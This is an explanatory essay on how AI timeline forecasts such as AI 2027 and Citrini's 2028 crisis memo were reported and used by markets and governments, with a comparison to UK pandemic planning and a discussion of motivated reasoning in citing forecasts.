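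A business article in Observer (2026) reported that AI 2027's authors found human-level AI "plausible" by 2027, then a few lines later called 2027 the "prophesied AGI moment". It also said they had moved their AGI forecast to between 2029 and 2032. That range is much closer to their January medians for the Automated Coder (late 2029 and early 2032) than to their medians for AGI (the end of 2030 and the start of 2035).

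These mistakes could easily affect how people prepare. If the director of the employment office had read a January headline saying doomsday was off, she might have shelved her retraining plan until the 2030s. By November the same forecasters expected AI to take over AI research within about a year. Their dates had moved a long way in both directions, but the headline would have made January's change look as if they were taking back a promise.

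### Prediction, thought experiment, warning or fiction

Readers also disagree about what kind of text *AI 2027* is. Kokotajlo and colleagues invited people to score it, and wrote that concrete predictions, with public disagreement from others, would make it possible to check years later who was right. Sun doubts many of the predictions but respects the authors for making claims that events can so clearly disprove.

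In Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, Saffron Huang's interviewer doubted that events could disprove AI 2027. If something predicted for November 2025 failed to happen, she expected the reply to be that the general trend still held. She was partly right, since a grade of "75% as fast" counts a missed date as a delay. But the August grading also recorded plain failures. In the story's mid-2026 chapter, China merges its AI projects into one national effort, and the group found no sign of this. The story's largest error was about how prominent AI would be in the public's mind. The grading so far covers only the run-up to the story's main events, so a good score for 2025 and 2026 is weak evidence about what superhuman AI would do afterwards.

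Other readers care less about the date, because they use the scenario to work out how one event might lead to another. Kokotajlo recommends writing scenarios for this reason. He told Sun that an earlier, unpublished one made him realise companies falling behind in the race would have a motive to call for regulation. In one of the role-playing games behind *AI 2027*, players used advanced AI to build reliable lie detectors. American and Chinese leaders could then use them to check whether the other side was keeping a treaty, but the president also used them to test his officials' loyalty, which led to a coup and a countercoup. Someone can learn from this without believing it will happen, let alone in 2027. Isshiki, who at first found the scenario close to fortune-telling, now recommends it as material for thought experiments. Lifland told Daniel Filan in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026)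 that the group wrote it because there were no good scenarios that tried to play events all the way through.

*AI 2027* was also a warning, although its authors wrote on the front page that it was not an exhortation. In their launch message, Kokotajlo and Lifland said they hoped the story would resemble reality closely enough to help people prepare. By November 2026 their group was calling for companies to pause or substantially slow development of the most advanced AI. Readers who took the scenario as a plea for caution in 2025 had therefore guessed its authors' concerns correctly, even if they had gone beyond the text.

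Huang objected instead that the smooth narrative, together with the authors' emphasis on their forecasting credentials, made the outcome seem inevitable to people who hadn't thought much about AI. In her view, the story gives readers almost nothing to do. Its two endings depend on whether a small committee votes 6–4 for or against slowing down, and the economy adopts AI without anyone seeming to decide that it should. A friend of hers who works in AI safety found the story depressing. Huang wished the authors had marked the points where a law or a company's decision could change the outcome, and had published their policy proposals alongside the story.

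According to Huang, Kokotajlo replied that the group didn't want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and didn't expect to have that much influence. He said recommendations would come later and would make more sense once people understood where events were heading by default. He also preferred a broad public conversation to persuading a handful of powerful people in private. Huang thought he probably underrated his influence.

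The text supports Kokotajlo's account of what AI 2027 claimed, since it describes one of many possible futures and has two endings. Huang objects to the impression the story leaves, which a disclaimer may not change. People tend to think an outcome is likelier when they can easily picture it, and the writers had worked hard to make this one easy to picture. When Sun asked Kokotajlo about misunderstandings, he said that people sometimes thought the group was more confident than it was, but that most seemed not to make that mistake. The group later added its note and published a list of press errors, which suggests that the mistake was more common than he had thought.

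The group later published a more hopeful scenario with policy proposals, *AI 2040*, but the impression of inevitability persisted. In November 2026, Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, still attributed to the authors the view that some version of a superintelligent future is inevitable, although he knew that one of their plans was to stop building such systems. He was struck that they described this plan in a few short paragraphs and the others in lurid detail. He also described the Superhuman AI Researcher as matching an employee of an AI company, whereas the authors define it as able to replace a team of the best researchers in the world.

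Antena 3 reported that Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of neuroscience at New York University, called the scenario a work of fiction and dismissed some of its conclusions as science-fiction nonsense. Kokotajlo answered this kind of criticism by telling Sun that most fiction aims to entertain or to prove a point, while his group tried to work out what would actually happen and only then had Alexander make it more entertaining. That is a fair description of how they worked, but the forecast's credibility depends on its evidence and model rather than on their intentions.

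### The criticism of the timelines model

A computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the model's code in 2025. Part of the model concerned the time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that AI can complete with a given reliability. The forecasters gave roughly 40% to 45% probability to a curve on which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the time needed for *all* later doublings together is limited:

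4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

After 45 months the horizon is infinite, whether the AI could initially do tasks lasting a nanosecond or a week. The forecasters allowed for no uncertainty about the 10%, though it strongly affected the date. titotal found little evidence for choosing this curve over others that would also fit the past data, and was alarmed that a popular story had made the model look more rigorous than it was.

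Lifland and Kokotajlo accepted several of the errors, corrected them and paid titotal a $500 bounty. They still defended a curve that speeds up, arguing that going from century-long to millennium-long tasks probably requires fewer new skills than going from one-day to ten-day tasks. They also said an imperfect model was better than none because other people could see its assumptions and criticise them. They maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, with a probability of about 25% to 40% in the corrected model.

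The criticism affected the forecast. In July 2025 Lifland moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model. A year later the AI Futures Project said that disagreement about how much the time-horizon trend would accelerate was a huge weakness of its method, and gave more weight to estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers. The return to 2027 in November doesn't show that the original model was right, since the new date depends mostly on METR's estimate.

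Titotal's discovery changes little for someone who read *AI 2027* to learn about possible events, but it matters a great deal to the director if she chose 2027 as her deadline because the charts looked scientific.

### If 2027 passes

Sun expects people to mock the authors when they inevitably get things wrong, and Kokotajlo told her that 2027 would be "a mess" for the same reason. The larger worry is that if the date turns out to be wrong, it would discredit other warnings about AI, including those from people who never mentioned 2027.

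How much credibility a forecaster should lose depends on what they claimed. Suppose the director thinks two forecasters are equally likely to understand AI. One gave AGI a 28% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, as in the invented distribution, and the other gave it 2%. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, the first forecaster gave that result a 72% chance and the second gave it 98%. By Bayes' rule, the director should lower her probability that the first forecaster is the better guide from 50% to 42% (0.72 / (0.72 + 0.98)). But if she remembers only the headline and wrongly thinks the first forecaster was 90% sure of AGI by the end of 2027, she will lower it to 9%, mostly because of that mistake.

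The forecast of November 2026 is riskier for its authors, who now think that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. If none does, that would count against them much more than it would have counted against *AI 2027*. They made the forecast conditional on no substantial deliberate slowdown, which is reasonable because they are asking for one. But if companies do slow down, a missed date won't show whether the forecast was wrong, and readers who have forgotten the condition will probably still count it as a failure.

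### How wording changes the date

The wording of a question sometimes moves the forecast date more than years of new evidence do. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2116 for machines that could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. Both questions were about what would be feasible, whether or not firms adopted it. Since an occupation consists of tasks, machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, so the second date should be no later than the first, but it was 69 years later.

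Perhaps "occupation" brings to mind a surgeon or a judge, and "task" something smaller. A journalist could honestly report either date as the expert view. The Forecasting Research Institute's newer conditional date of 2050 came from different experts and a third definition, so the change from 2047 doesn't mean experts have become more cautious.

Climate researchers have had a similar problem with a label. RCP8.5, a pathway in which greenhouse gas emissions stay very high throughout the century, began as a high-end case. But many studies and news reports presented it as "business as usual", the future to expect without new climate policies. In *Emissions – the "business as usual" story is misleading* (2020), Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued that the pathway had become increasingly implausible, partly because it would require an enormous expansion of coal use. They wanted researchers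 to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely one.

An engineer who designs a sea wall may have good reason to test it against RCP8.5, and the director may want to know whether her office could cope with the events of *AI 2027*. Both would be wrong to assume that the case they are testing is the one to expect. But *AI 2027* was never purely a worst case. Its authors thought 2027 more likely than any other single year and have since become more confident in an early date, so treating the scenario as an extreme case would also misrepresent their view.

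### Stating a range of dates

Several people have proposed that forecasters give a range of years instead of a single date. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, argues for broad timelines, which make clear that AGI could come very soon or decades from now. There were also suggestions about how to present forecasts. Sun wanted the *AI 2027* website to keep a running list of the evidence that had changed its authors' minds. A commenter on the group's list of press errors suggested assigning each probability level a fixed word, so that a word like "likely" would always mean the same thing.

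The forecaster with the invented distribution could say in one sentence that there is a 10% chance of AGI by early 2027, a 50% chance by late summer 2029, and an 80% chance by the end of 2035. Readers would be unlikely to mistake this for a promise about 2027, and the director would see that a plan for 2027 alone leaves out most of the possibilities. Reporters would also be less likely to report a delay that hasn't happened, because they could compare the same three figures a year later.

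A range needs the same care with definitions as a single date. If the forecaster uses "AGI" to mean the automation of every task, a reader who takes it to mean the automation of every occupation may misunderstand all three dates. A range is also harder to fit into a title. The AI Futures Project publishes full probability distributions for its forecasts, but its November 2026 post has the subtitle *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*.

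## What markets and governments did when one scenario dominated

Unlike most of the people who argued in print about *AI 2027*, investors and governments control budgets and leave records of how they use them. In February 2026, a scenario about AI and unemployment may have prompted some investors to sell shares. At least one very senior US government official has read *AI 2027*. Neither case provides much evidence about preparation, so the most useful evidence comes from an older case unrelated to AI, in which the United Kingdom planned for an influenza pandemic but then faced a coronavirus pandemic.

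### A memo from June 2028

On Sunday 22 February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, an essay written with Alap Shah as a memo from June 2028. Its opening lines, which OODA Loop reprinted under the same title, describe it as "a scenario, not a prediction". Citrini hoped it would leave readers more prepared for unlikely but very bad outcomes.

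In the memo's scenario for 2028, US unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen 38%. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, summarises how this happens. AI agents replace software engineers, financial advisers and middle managers. Firms spend the saved wages on more AI, which lets them lay off more people. Formerly well-paid workers default on their mortgages, and software companies default on their loans because customers now build their own software. Citrini called the output from AI "Ghost GDP" because its benefits go to the owners of computing power and never reach ordinary consumers.

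The essay also described a threat to companies that earn money as middlemen. Krugman's *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market* quotes its example of DoorDash, a food-delivery company. In the example, dozens of competitors use AI agents to write the code for delivery apps, launch them within weeks, and pass 90–95% of the delivery fee to the driver, so DoorDash's profit margin almost disappears.

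On Monday the S&P 500 fell 1.0% and the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 1.7%, or 821 points, according to the Associated Press report *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs* (Choe, 2026). Software shares fell 3.82%, and IBM fell about 13% in its worst day since 2000.

### Other reasons for the fall

Investors also had tariff news to react to. On Friday the Supreme Court had struck down many of President Trump's tariffs, and on Saturday he announced a temporary 15% tariff on other countries. Choe's report attributed Monday's fall to the tariffs and to fear of AI competition, and didn't mention Citrini. Zahn's headline for ABC News, *Dow closes down more than 800 points after Trump ratchets up tariffs* (2026), also cited the tariffs. Edwards (2026) named both the tariffs and the essay in *With his tariff plan in tatters*, and thought the essay explained much of the fall in software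 shares. Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested only that fiction may have partly caused the dip.

Journalists even disagreed about why individual companies' shares fell. CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity software company, fell 9.8%. Small (2026), in *The Dow Dropped 800 Points*, included it among the companies that fell after the report went viral, while Choe pointed to a new Anthropic tool that finds security flaws in code. The cause was similarly unclear for IBM. The Irish Times' *Wall Street's latest AI jitters reveal a nervous market* noted that Anthropic had announced its tools could handle COBOL, an old programming language at the core of some of IBM's business.

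Shares in the payment companies Visa, Mastercard and American Express also fell, which is slightly better evidence that the essay mattered. These companies are middlemen of the kind Citrini wrote about, and a tool for old code or security flaws poses no obvious threat to them. But tariffs can also hurt card companies if higher prices lead people to buy less.

Investors had also been selling on fears about AI before the essay existed. On 12 February the S&P 500 fell 1.6%, more than it did after the essay, as investors sold shares in companies that AI might harm (Choe, 2026, *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again*). Five days later, Flight (2026) complained in *Infl-AI-tion Risks* that such fears were driving markets while the economic data pointed the other way. So the essay may have given investors a clearer story for fears they already had. It could still have caused some of Monday's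 selling, but measuring only from Monday would attribute to it a trend that began weeks earlier.

An event study can sometimes separate causes like these. Researchers estimate how a group of shares would normally have moved, given the movement of a comparison group, and treat any difference from that as the effect of the news. There seems to be no published event study of the Citrini essay. The closest is in *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026), which covers the same days but is about Anthropic's COBOL news. Gong compared eight companies that earn money from maintaining or modernising old systems, including IBM, with seven other software and infrastructure companies.

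From 23 to 25 February, the eight companies fell 6.39% more than expected from the comparison group. When Gong started the window on the 24th, the gap was only 0.92%, so most of the extra fall came on Monday the 23rd, the first trading day after the essay and the new tariff. The tariff affected the whole market, so comparing the eight with other technology companies should remove some of its effect. The comparison can't separate the effect of the essay from that of the COBOL announcement.

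Gong's comparison group would also hide part of any effect the essay had. It includes Salesforce, Adobe and other companies that sell software by subscription, the business Citrini expected to collapse. If the essay made investors sell all software shares, the method would treat that fall as normal. Gong calls the exercise exploratory and designed it to answer a different question. A better study of the essay would compare the companies it named with similar companies it left out, though some of the named companies had other bad news that day.

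*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) gives some idea of what investors usually react to. It found that shares which tend to move with AI did especially well around major AI model releases, although much of their advantage built up gradually in between. Unlike the essay, however, a model release contains new information.

*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) tested whether shares more exposed to news about a given type of AI risk earned different average returns, using 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025. It found consistent evidence only for misinformation, not for socioeconomic and environmental harm, the category closest to Citrini's subject. That makes a lasting reaction to Citrini's essay a little less likely, but average returns over ten years could easily miss a reaction that lasted a day.

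### Two days later

The index recovered quickly. The first row of the table is worked out from Monday's close and the size of Monday's fall.

| Date | S&P 500 at close | Change on the day |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 20 February | 6,909.51 | – |
| Monday 23 February | 6,837.75 | −1.0% |
| Tuesday 24 February | 6,890.07 | +0.8% |
| Wednesday 25 February | 6,946.13 | +0.8% |

By Tuesday evening the S&P 500 had regained nearly three-quarters of Monday's loss, according to CBA's *US stocks rise after getting a reminder of AI's potential upsides* (2026), and on Wednesday it closed about 0.5% above Friday's level. The chipmaker AMD announced a large deal with Meta on Tuesday. *Reality of Nvidia earnings beat wipes out Monday's spooked stock swoon* (Choe, 2026) credits Nvidia and other technology companies with Wednesday's rise. Nvidia published its profits only after trading ended that day, although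 the article's headline attributes the recovery to them.

Good news about chips could lift the index while the companies in Citrini's story stayed down. IBM regained only 2.7% on Tuesday, leaving it almost 11% below Friday's close (Fortune, 2026). The index wouldn't show whether investors had changed their minds about particular companies for longer than two days.

Even Monday's fall implies a surprisingly small change in belief. Suppose the whole 1.04% was due to the essay, and that in Citrini's crisis shares would be worth 38% less than otherwise. Investors would then have raised their estimate of the chance of that crisis by

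1.04% / 38% ≈ 2.7 percentage points

This simplification ignores how far away 2028 was and how much investors dislike risk, and it attributes the whole drop to the essay. Still, if investors had only raised their estimate of the crisis's probability from, say, 2% to 5%, the 821-point drop in the Dow would have looked much the same as if they had come to believe the crisis would happen.

### Objections to the scenario

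Citadel Securities (2026), a large trading firm, published a reply on Tuesday pointing out that unemployment was 4.28%, job postings for software engineers had risen 11% in a year, and the share of people using generative AI at work every day was fairly stable. These figures are good evidence that mass displacement had not yet begun, but much weaker evidence about 2028, since a scenario in which jobs disappear quickly would also start with low unemployment.

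The reply argued more generally that firms don't necessarily adopt a technology as fast as it can improve itself. Replacing office workers on Citrini's scale would take far more computing power than firms use today. Rising demand would make that power more expensive, and firms would stop replacing people once the computing cost more than the worker. How soon that happens depends on how quickly new chips and data centres push the cost down, which the reply didn't estimate.

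Citadel Securities also argued that measured output can't boom while total spending collapses, because everything an economy produces is counted as spending by consumers, investors, governments or foreign buyers. If wages fall and profits rise, owners will spend, invest or pay tax on at least some of the profits. The firm argued that a lasting slump would happen only if AI replaced nearly all labour, governments did nothing and investment failed to make up the difference.

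This is a serious problem for "Ghost GDP", but it doesn't rule out a slower kind of harm. Lichtenberg cites the "Engels' pause", economists' name for a period in industrialising Britain when output per person grew while wages stagnated. An economy could satisfy every accounting identity and still leave an employment office with thousands of clerks to retrain.

Krugman accepted that AI might disrupt industries quickly, as streaming did when it wiped out video rental shops within a few years. But he couldn't think of a case in which such disruption caused a general financial crisis, because people who gain from lower prices spend more elsewhere. He made one exception, for a case where the losers had so much debt that they had to cut their spending sharply, but he saw no evidence for that. In the essay, mortgages and software loans were that debt. The disagreement is therefore about how much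 the people and companies AI would hurt have borrowed, which someone could investigate without deciding when AI will become superhuman.

Krugman also asked why investors would react to an essay that contained no new facts. He compared the reaction to the one caused by Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, which he thought frightened people who were already anxious about depression and war. In 2026, investors were anxious about tariffs and a possible attack on Iran. The historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow have argued that newspapers greatly exaggerated the 1938 panic. News coverage may have exaggerated the essay's effect too, since reporters who need to explain an ordinary 1% fall have a reason to prefer a frightening scenario as the cause.

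Investors had few numbers that might have helped them resist a good story. The Irish Times cites a Goldman Sachs finding that 70% of S&P 500 companies had mentioned AI on their earnings calls but only two had quantified its effect on earnings.

### Selling shares and preparing for layoffs

An investor who sells her software shares is responding to a scenario, and if she keeps the cash in case she loses her job, she is also preparing for it a little. But the sale only transfers the shares to someone else, so the economy as a whole has no more trainers, savings or emergency plans than before. If Citrini's crisis arrived, the fall in IBM's share price two years earlier would not have helped the clerks in the director's region.

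Share prices can affect preparation indirectly. A software company whose shares have fallen may find it harder to raise money, so it might cancel training or hurry to develop its own AI. Lenders might become more cautious about software companies and cause some of the defaults to happen sooner. These effects would take longer than two days to appear, and a daily share price can't reveal them. Monday's trading doesn't show crowding out either, because investors were also selling over tariffs.

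Officials at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had begun thinking about AI before the essay. In a speech to business economists in New York on 17 February, *What will artificial intelligence mean for the labor market and the economy?*, Fed governor Barr (2026) set out three scenarios, including one with a large population of unemployable workers (Gioino, 2026, *Fed governor lays out 3 AI scenarios*). After the essay, another governor, Christopher Waller, called its fears about jobs overstated. A third, Lisa Cook, said the Fed was already including AI in its forecasts (CPA Practice Advisor, 2026, *Cook Says Fed May Not Be Able to Counter AI-Driven Job Loss*). None of this suggests that the essay changed the Fed's plans.

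In June 2026, after publishing the February essay about a crash, Citrini (2026) wrote in *Macro Memo* that it was "medium-term bullish" on both the US economy and US shares. The essay's label had told readers that the firm could think a disaster deserved attention and still expect something better, so the memo would seem like a reversal only to those who had read the essay as a forecast.

### Who read AI 2027 in government

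On 15 May 2025 the New York Times published columnist Ross Douthat's interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s lead author, with the transcript headlined *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025). Six days later it published Douthat's interview with Vice-President JD Vance, who mentioned that he had read the paper by Douthat's recent guest, evidently *AI 2027*.

Officials rarely confirm that they have read a scenario, but Vance did. He didn't sound persuaded by it. On jobs, he argued that technology more often makes workers productive than replaces them, and noted that cash machines had not put bank tellers out of work. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI development if systems seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might continue.

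*AI 2027* also describes a race in which neither side dares to stop, but Vance's answer may not reflect its influence. He had told a summit in Paris in February 2025, two months before *AI 2027* appeared, that worrying about safety wouldn't win the AI future. He may already have thought the United States had to stay ahead. If so, the interview doesn't show whether reading the scenario changed nothing or made him take the danger more seriously without changing what he thought the country could do about it.

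Showing that the scenario changed a plan would require documents, such as a budget request that mentions *AI 2027* or drafts of a policy from before and after officials read it. Neither is easy to find. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published two months after the interview, mostly aims to speed up AI development. It also proposes a research hub at the Department of Labor, with scenario planning for "a range of potential AI impact levels". That planning would cover several futures, and the plan doesn't attribute the idea to *AI 2027*.

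No public budget, official exercise or statute seems to give a single AI scenario as its reason. The findings in SB 53, California's 2025 law on transparency at companies developing the most advanced AI, refer to the recommendations of a state expert group. The UK's Government Office for Science published five scenarios for AI in 2030, including one in which AI disappoints, more than a year before *AI 2027*. Officials may still have used a single scenario in a classified exercise or an unrecorded conversation, so the lack of public examples is only moderate evidence that no such scenario influenced them.

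Governments may also have had few preparations that a scenario could change. In *J. D. Vance's AI Doctrine* (The Atlantic, June 2026), Nathaniel Persily, who co-directs Stanford Law School's AI initiative, said that no country seemed to have a well-thought-out plan for AI's effects on the workforce. He may have overlooked one, but if he is roughly right, *AI 2027* had by then reached the vice-president without producing the kind of preparation its authors said they hoped for.

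### Planning for the wrong pandemic

In July 2024, Heather Hallett, the retired judge who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, concluded in its first report that before 2020 the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The inquiry could question ministers and officials and compare their plans, exercises and spending. No comparable record exists for AI scenarios.

Officials had considered other diseases, but thought their consequences would be far smaller. For pandemic influenza, the government's public National Risk Register of 2017 allowed for up to half the population falling ill and between 20,000 and 750,000 deaths. For a new infectious disease, the figures were several thousand people with symptoms and perhaps 100 deaths. A planner who trusted those figures would have been sensible to spend nearly all her time on influenza. Covid-19 was a new infectious disease, but its consequences were closer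 to those listed for pandemic influenza.

The government's only pandemic strategy, from 2011, was about influenza. It assumed that nobody could stop a new influenza virus from spreading, so the government planned to treat the sick, keep services running and cope with the deaths. That assumption made some sense for influenza, because people typically pass it on within two or three days of being infected, which leaves health workers very little time to trace their contacts. The early coronavirus took somewhat longer to pass on, so fast testing and tracing could prevent more infections, although people often spread the virus before they had symptoms.

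The 2011 strategy suggested that its plans could be adapted to other diseases, such as SARS, an earlier coronavirus, but there was no large-scale testing system to adapt. Hallett criticised the lack of preparation for mass testing, tracing and isolation. Officials had also given too little thought to quarantine at the border, to protecting the people most at risk, and to what a lockdown would do to schools, jobs and poorer households. In March 2020 the government stopped trying to test and trace most cases in the community, partly because it had so little capacity.

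Some of the planning for an influenza pandemic was also useful for Covid-19. Officials had drafted an emergency pandemic bill, which became the basis for the Coronavirus Act 2020. A national stockpile supplied hospitals with masks and gloves in the first weeks, though it had no gowns. Planning for large numbers of deaths was useful too. The stockpiled influenza drugs were no help, because they act on a different virus. The measures that carried over generally dealt with the effects of mass illness rather than with a particular virus.

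In February 2016 English health officials held Exercise Alice, a rehearsal for an outbreak of MERS, which is caused by a coronavirus. Participants asked for a plan to test people outside hospitals, a system for following up contacts, and a comparison of quarantine with self-isolation. The country lacked much the same things four years later. Planners had therefore considered a coronavirus outbreak and learned the right lessons from it, but their main plan was still for influenza.

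The UK didn't prepare very well for the favoured scenario either. In October 2016 about 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, which simulated a severe influenza pandemic and found that the UK's plans and capacity couldn't cope with one. Much of the follow-up then stopped because the government moved staff to Operation Yellowhammer, its preparation for leaving the European Union without a deal. Of these cases, this is the clearest example of preparation for one scenario crowding out preparation for another. It could happen even if officials thought a pandemic was as likely as before, because only Brexit had a deadline. Some witnesses argued that the no-deal work later helped, since it had trained staff for emergencies and improved the supply of medicines.

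Hallett thought it was understandable to prioritize influenza, but objected that planners had effectively excluded other kinds of disease. She also blamed an overcomplicated system of committees, advisers who rarely challenged each other, and a failure to act on the results of exercises. With so many causes, it's hard to know how much of the damage a broader set of scenarios would have prevented. If the UK had written a coronavirus plan in 2016, Operation Yellowhammer might have interrupted it too.

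The UK is usually compared with South Korea. After 186 people there caught MERS in 2015 and 38 died, the government expanded its ability to test and trace, and in 2020 it did both quickly. It too had prepared for one memorable kind of outbreak, and the next pandemic resembled it. Preparing for one dominant scenario can therefore work well if the scenario is close enough to what happens. But South Korea also had different laws, hospitals and public attitudes to tracing, so its response doesn't show how the UK would have done with a different plan.

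Among her ten recommendations, Hallett asked governments to stop relying on a single "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk and to assess a wider range, including milder and different versions of the same danger. She also asked them to consider how to prevent an emergency as well as how to cope with one. Otherwise, planners could treat the number of deaths as fixed and ask only for more mortuary space. She also wanted a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, published plans for acting on its findings, and "red teams" of outsiders to challenge the official assumptions.

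Exercise Alice suggests that acting on an exercise's findings may matter more than the number of scenarios rehearsed. The UK could have rehearsed ten diseases and still had nobody to trace contacts in 2020 if it hadn't acted on the reports. A planner with limited staff might do better to identify the measures that the ten outbreaks have in common, as in capability-based planning, and make sure that at least those exist.

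### The missing comparison

We don't know how investors would have reacted that Monday to the tariffs and Anthropic's announcements without Citrini's essay, what Vance would have done if he hadn't read *AI 2027*, or how the United Kingdom would have fared if it had spent the 2010s planning for several diseases. Other investors, officials and countries can serve as comparisons, but they differ in too many ways to show how much the dominant scenario mattered.

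No published study appears to have measured how an institution prepared for several AI futures before and after a forecast came out. US states' workforce plans would be a reasonable place to try. A federal job-training law requires each state to write a four-year plan and revise it after two years, so states produced plans in 2024, before *AI 2027*, and had to revise them in 2026. A researcher could compare the money in each version for workers displaced by AI with the money for recessions, factory closures and slow local growth. Any change between the two versions would also reflect everything else that happened in those two years, including the arrival of much better AI systems. To isolate the effect of a scenario, the researcher would at least need to know which states' planners had read one.

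## Forecasts used to support conclusions reached beforehand

A state's planners might cite *AI 2027* in a request for retraining money even if the scenario hadn't changed their plans. They might have wanted the money for years and be citing whatever seems likely to get it. People in debates about AI often accuse each other of using forecasts this way, but the accusation is hard to prove.

People who use a forecast to support a conclusion they reached beforehand are not necessarily lying. They may be engaging in motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence so that it favours a conclusion one already wants. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda argued that people who want to reach a conclusion still try to be reasonable. They look for a justification that would persuade an impartial observer, and generally accept the conclusion only if they find one.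 But what they want influences which facts they remember and which rules of reasoning they apply, so they can sincerely believe they have been objective.

Kunda described an experiment in which people read an article claiming that caffeine endangered women's health. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than other women. Men's opinions didn't depend on how much they consumed, which suggests that these women doubted the article because it implied they were at risk, and not because people who consume a lot of caffeine know more about it.

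If Kunda is right, people can deceive themselves more easily when the evidence is varied. They can find a respectable forecast of AGI whether they want an early date or a late one.

### Choosing what to cite

The forecasts that the director of the employment office has already seen give her several choices.

| Choice | To make AGI sound near | To make AGI sound distant |
|---|---|---|
| Which forecast | Metaculus median: November 2030 | Expert panel's median: 2050 |
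| Which definition | Machines better at every task: 2047 | Machines better at every occupation: 2116 |
| Which percentile | Expert panel's 25% date: 2039 | Expert panel's 75% date: 2065 |
| Whether a missed date counts | "Events are at 65% of the predicted pace" | "The predicted events didn't happen" |

Someone who has already reached a conclusion can choose between forecasts even within a single publication. In their November 2026 update, Lifland and colleagues estimated the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways. A version of their main model, restricted to match METR's estimate of current progress, gave a median of February 2027. Extrapolating from technical staff's own reports of how much AI speeds them up gave mid-2028.

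Someone who wants to excuse a forecast that missed its date can usually find a reason. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That didn't happen across the industry. An admirer could say he was right about what AI could do and wrong only about how fast programmers would adopt it, while a critic could call it a failed forecast. Both descriptions may be fair, but someone who switches between them depending on who made the forecast is probably defending a conclusion they had already reached.

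People can also use a single distribution to support opposite conclusions. The invented forecaster from the discussion of *AI 2027* gave AGI a 28% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. The director writes in her budget request that there is "more than a one-in-four chance of AGI by the end of 2027". The finance officer, who wants to wait, writes that "AGI will probably not arrive by the end of 2027", since there is a 72% chance that it won't. Both describe the forecast correctly, and they don't disagree about AI.

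The quoted percentage can't settle whether to fund the retraining programme until someone works out what chance of mass layoffs would justify it. At a cost of $1 million, the programme needed only a 5% chance, because it would prevent $20 million of harm. If AGI would cause the layoffs, the finance officer's 72% is therefore no argument against it. At $8 million, the programme would need a 40% chance, and the director's 28% wouldn't be enough. But if the training would still help clerks who lose their jobs by the end of 2029, the relevant chance is 54%, and the programme is worth funding even at $8 million. The right cut-off year therefore depends on how long the training stays useful, and a director who instead picks the year for the percentage it gives is using the forecast to support a decision already made.

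People can plan for an early date without being biased. In *Allocating Risk Mitigation Across Time* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt argued that extra work on a problem tends to achieve more if the deadline comes early, because fewer people will have worked on it by then. A planner might therefore concentrate on a date she gives only a 20% chance, for reasons she could have written down before seeing any forecast.

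### The charge against short timelines

In a 2019 essay called *The AI Timelines Scam*, Jessica Taylor, a former AI safety researcher, argued that social pressures were pushing forecasts towards early dates. People who promise results soon tend to attract more funding than those who promise them in fifty years. She also described an AI organisation that expected AGI within about 20 years. Outsiders couldn't check this forecast because the organisation kept many of its reasons secret, on the grounds that publishing them would help others build AGI sooner.

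The organisation may still have had a good reason for secrecy. Somebody who knows how to combine two techniques into something dangerous shouldn't publish the method to win an argument about dates. One reply to Taylor suggested, as a compromise, that forecasters publish their probabilities and say roughly what share of their reasoning they are withholding, so that readers could at least discount the secret part.

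Others objected that most of the people they knew with short timelines worked for nonprofits, not companies. Taylor's defenders answered that nonprofits and universities also benefit when a technology seems dangerous, because people then come to them for advice. There was also pressure towards long timelines, because many AI researchers remembered when exaggerated promises had led to funding cuts, and they thought long timelines sounded more scientific. A critic told Taylor that she could have written an equally convincing essay about bias towards long timelines. She disagreed, but acknowledged that she would have written a very different essay, or none, if she had found the technical arguments for early AGI persuasive. Her suspicion of the motives behind short timelines therefore depended partly on her earlier judgment of the evidence.

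Taylor compared the fear of falling behind in AI with the "missile gap", the belief in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union was overtaking the United States in long-range nuclear missiles. She called this a lie that the US Air Force told to justify building more weapons. Historians agree there was no gap but are less sure that the Air Force lied.

According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, the Air Force gave higher projections than the other services, and John F. Kennedy preferred its figures to the ones he heard from President Eisenhower's officials. But the article also warns that it is hard to reach definite conclusions about the motives of either Kennedy or the Air Force. A CIA (1975) history describes a dispute within the intelligence agencies about how many missiles the Soviet Union intended to build and how quickly. Nobody could photograph those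 intentions, and the missiles themselves were hard to find. Day's *Of myths and missiles* explains that the first successful spy-satellite mission, in August 1960, reduced the uncertainty, but that until late 1961 the agencies had no definitive proof that Siberia wasn't full of missiles. An Air Force officer could have sincerely believed a high estimate in 1959, even though his service stood to gain from it.

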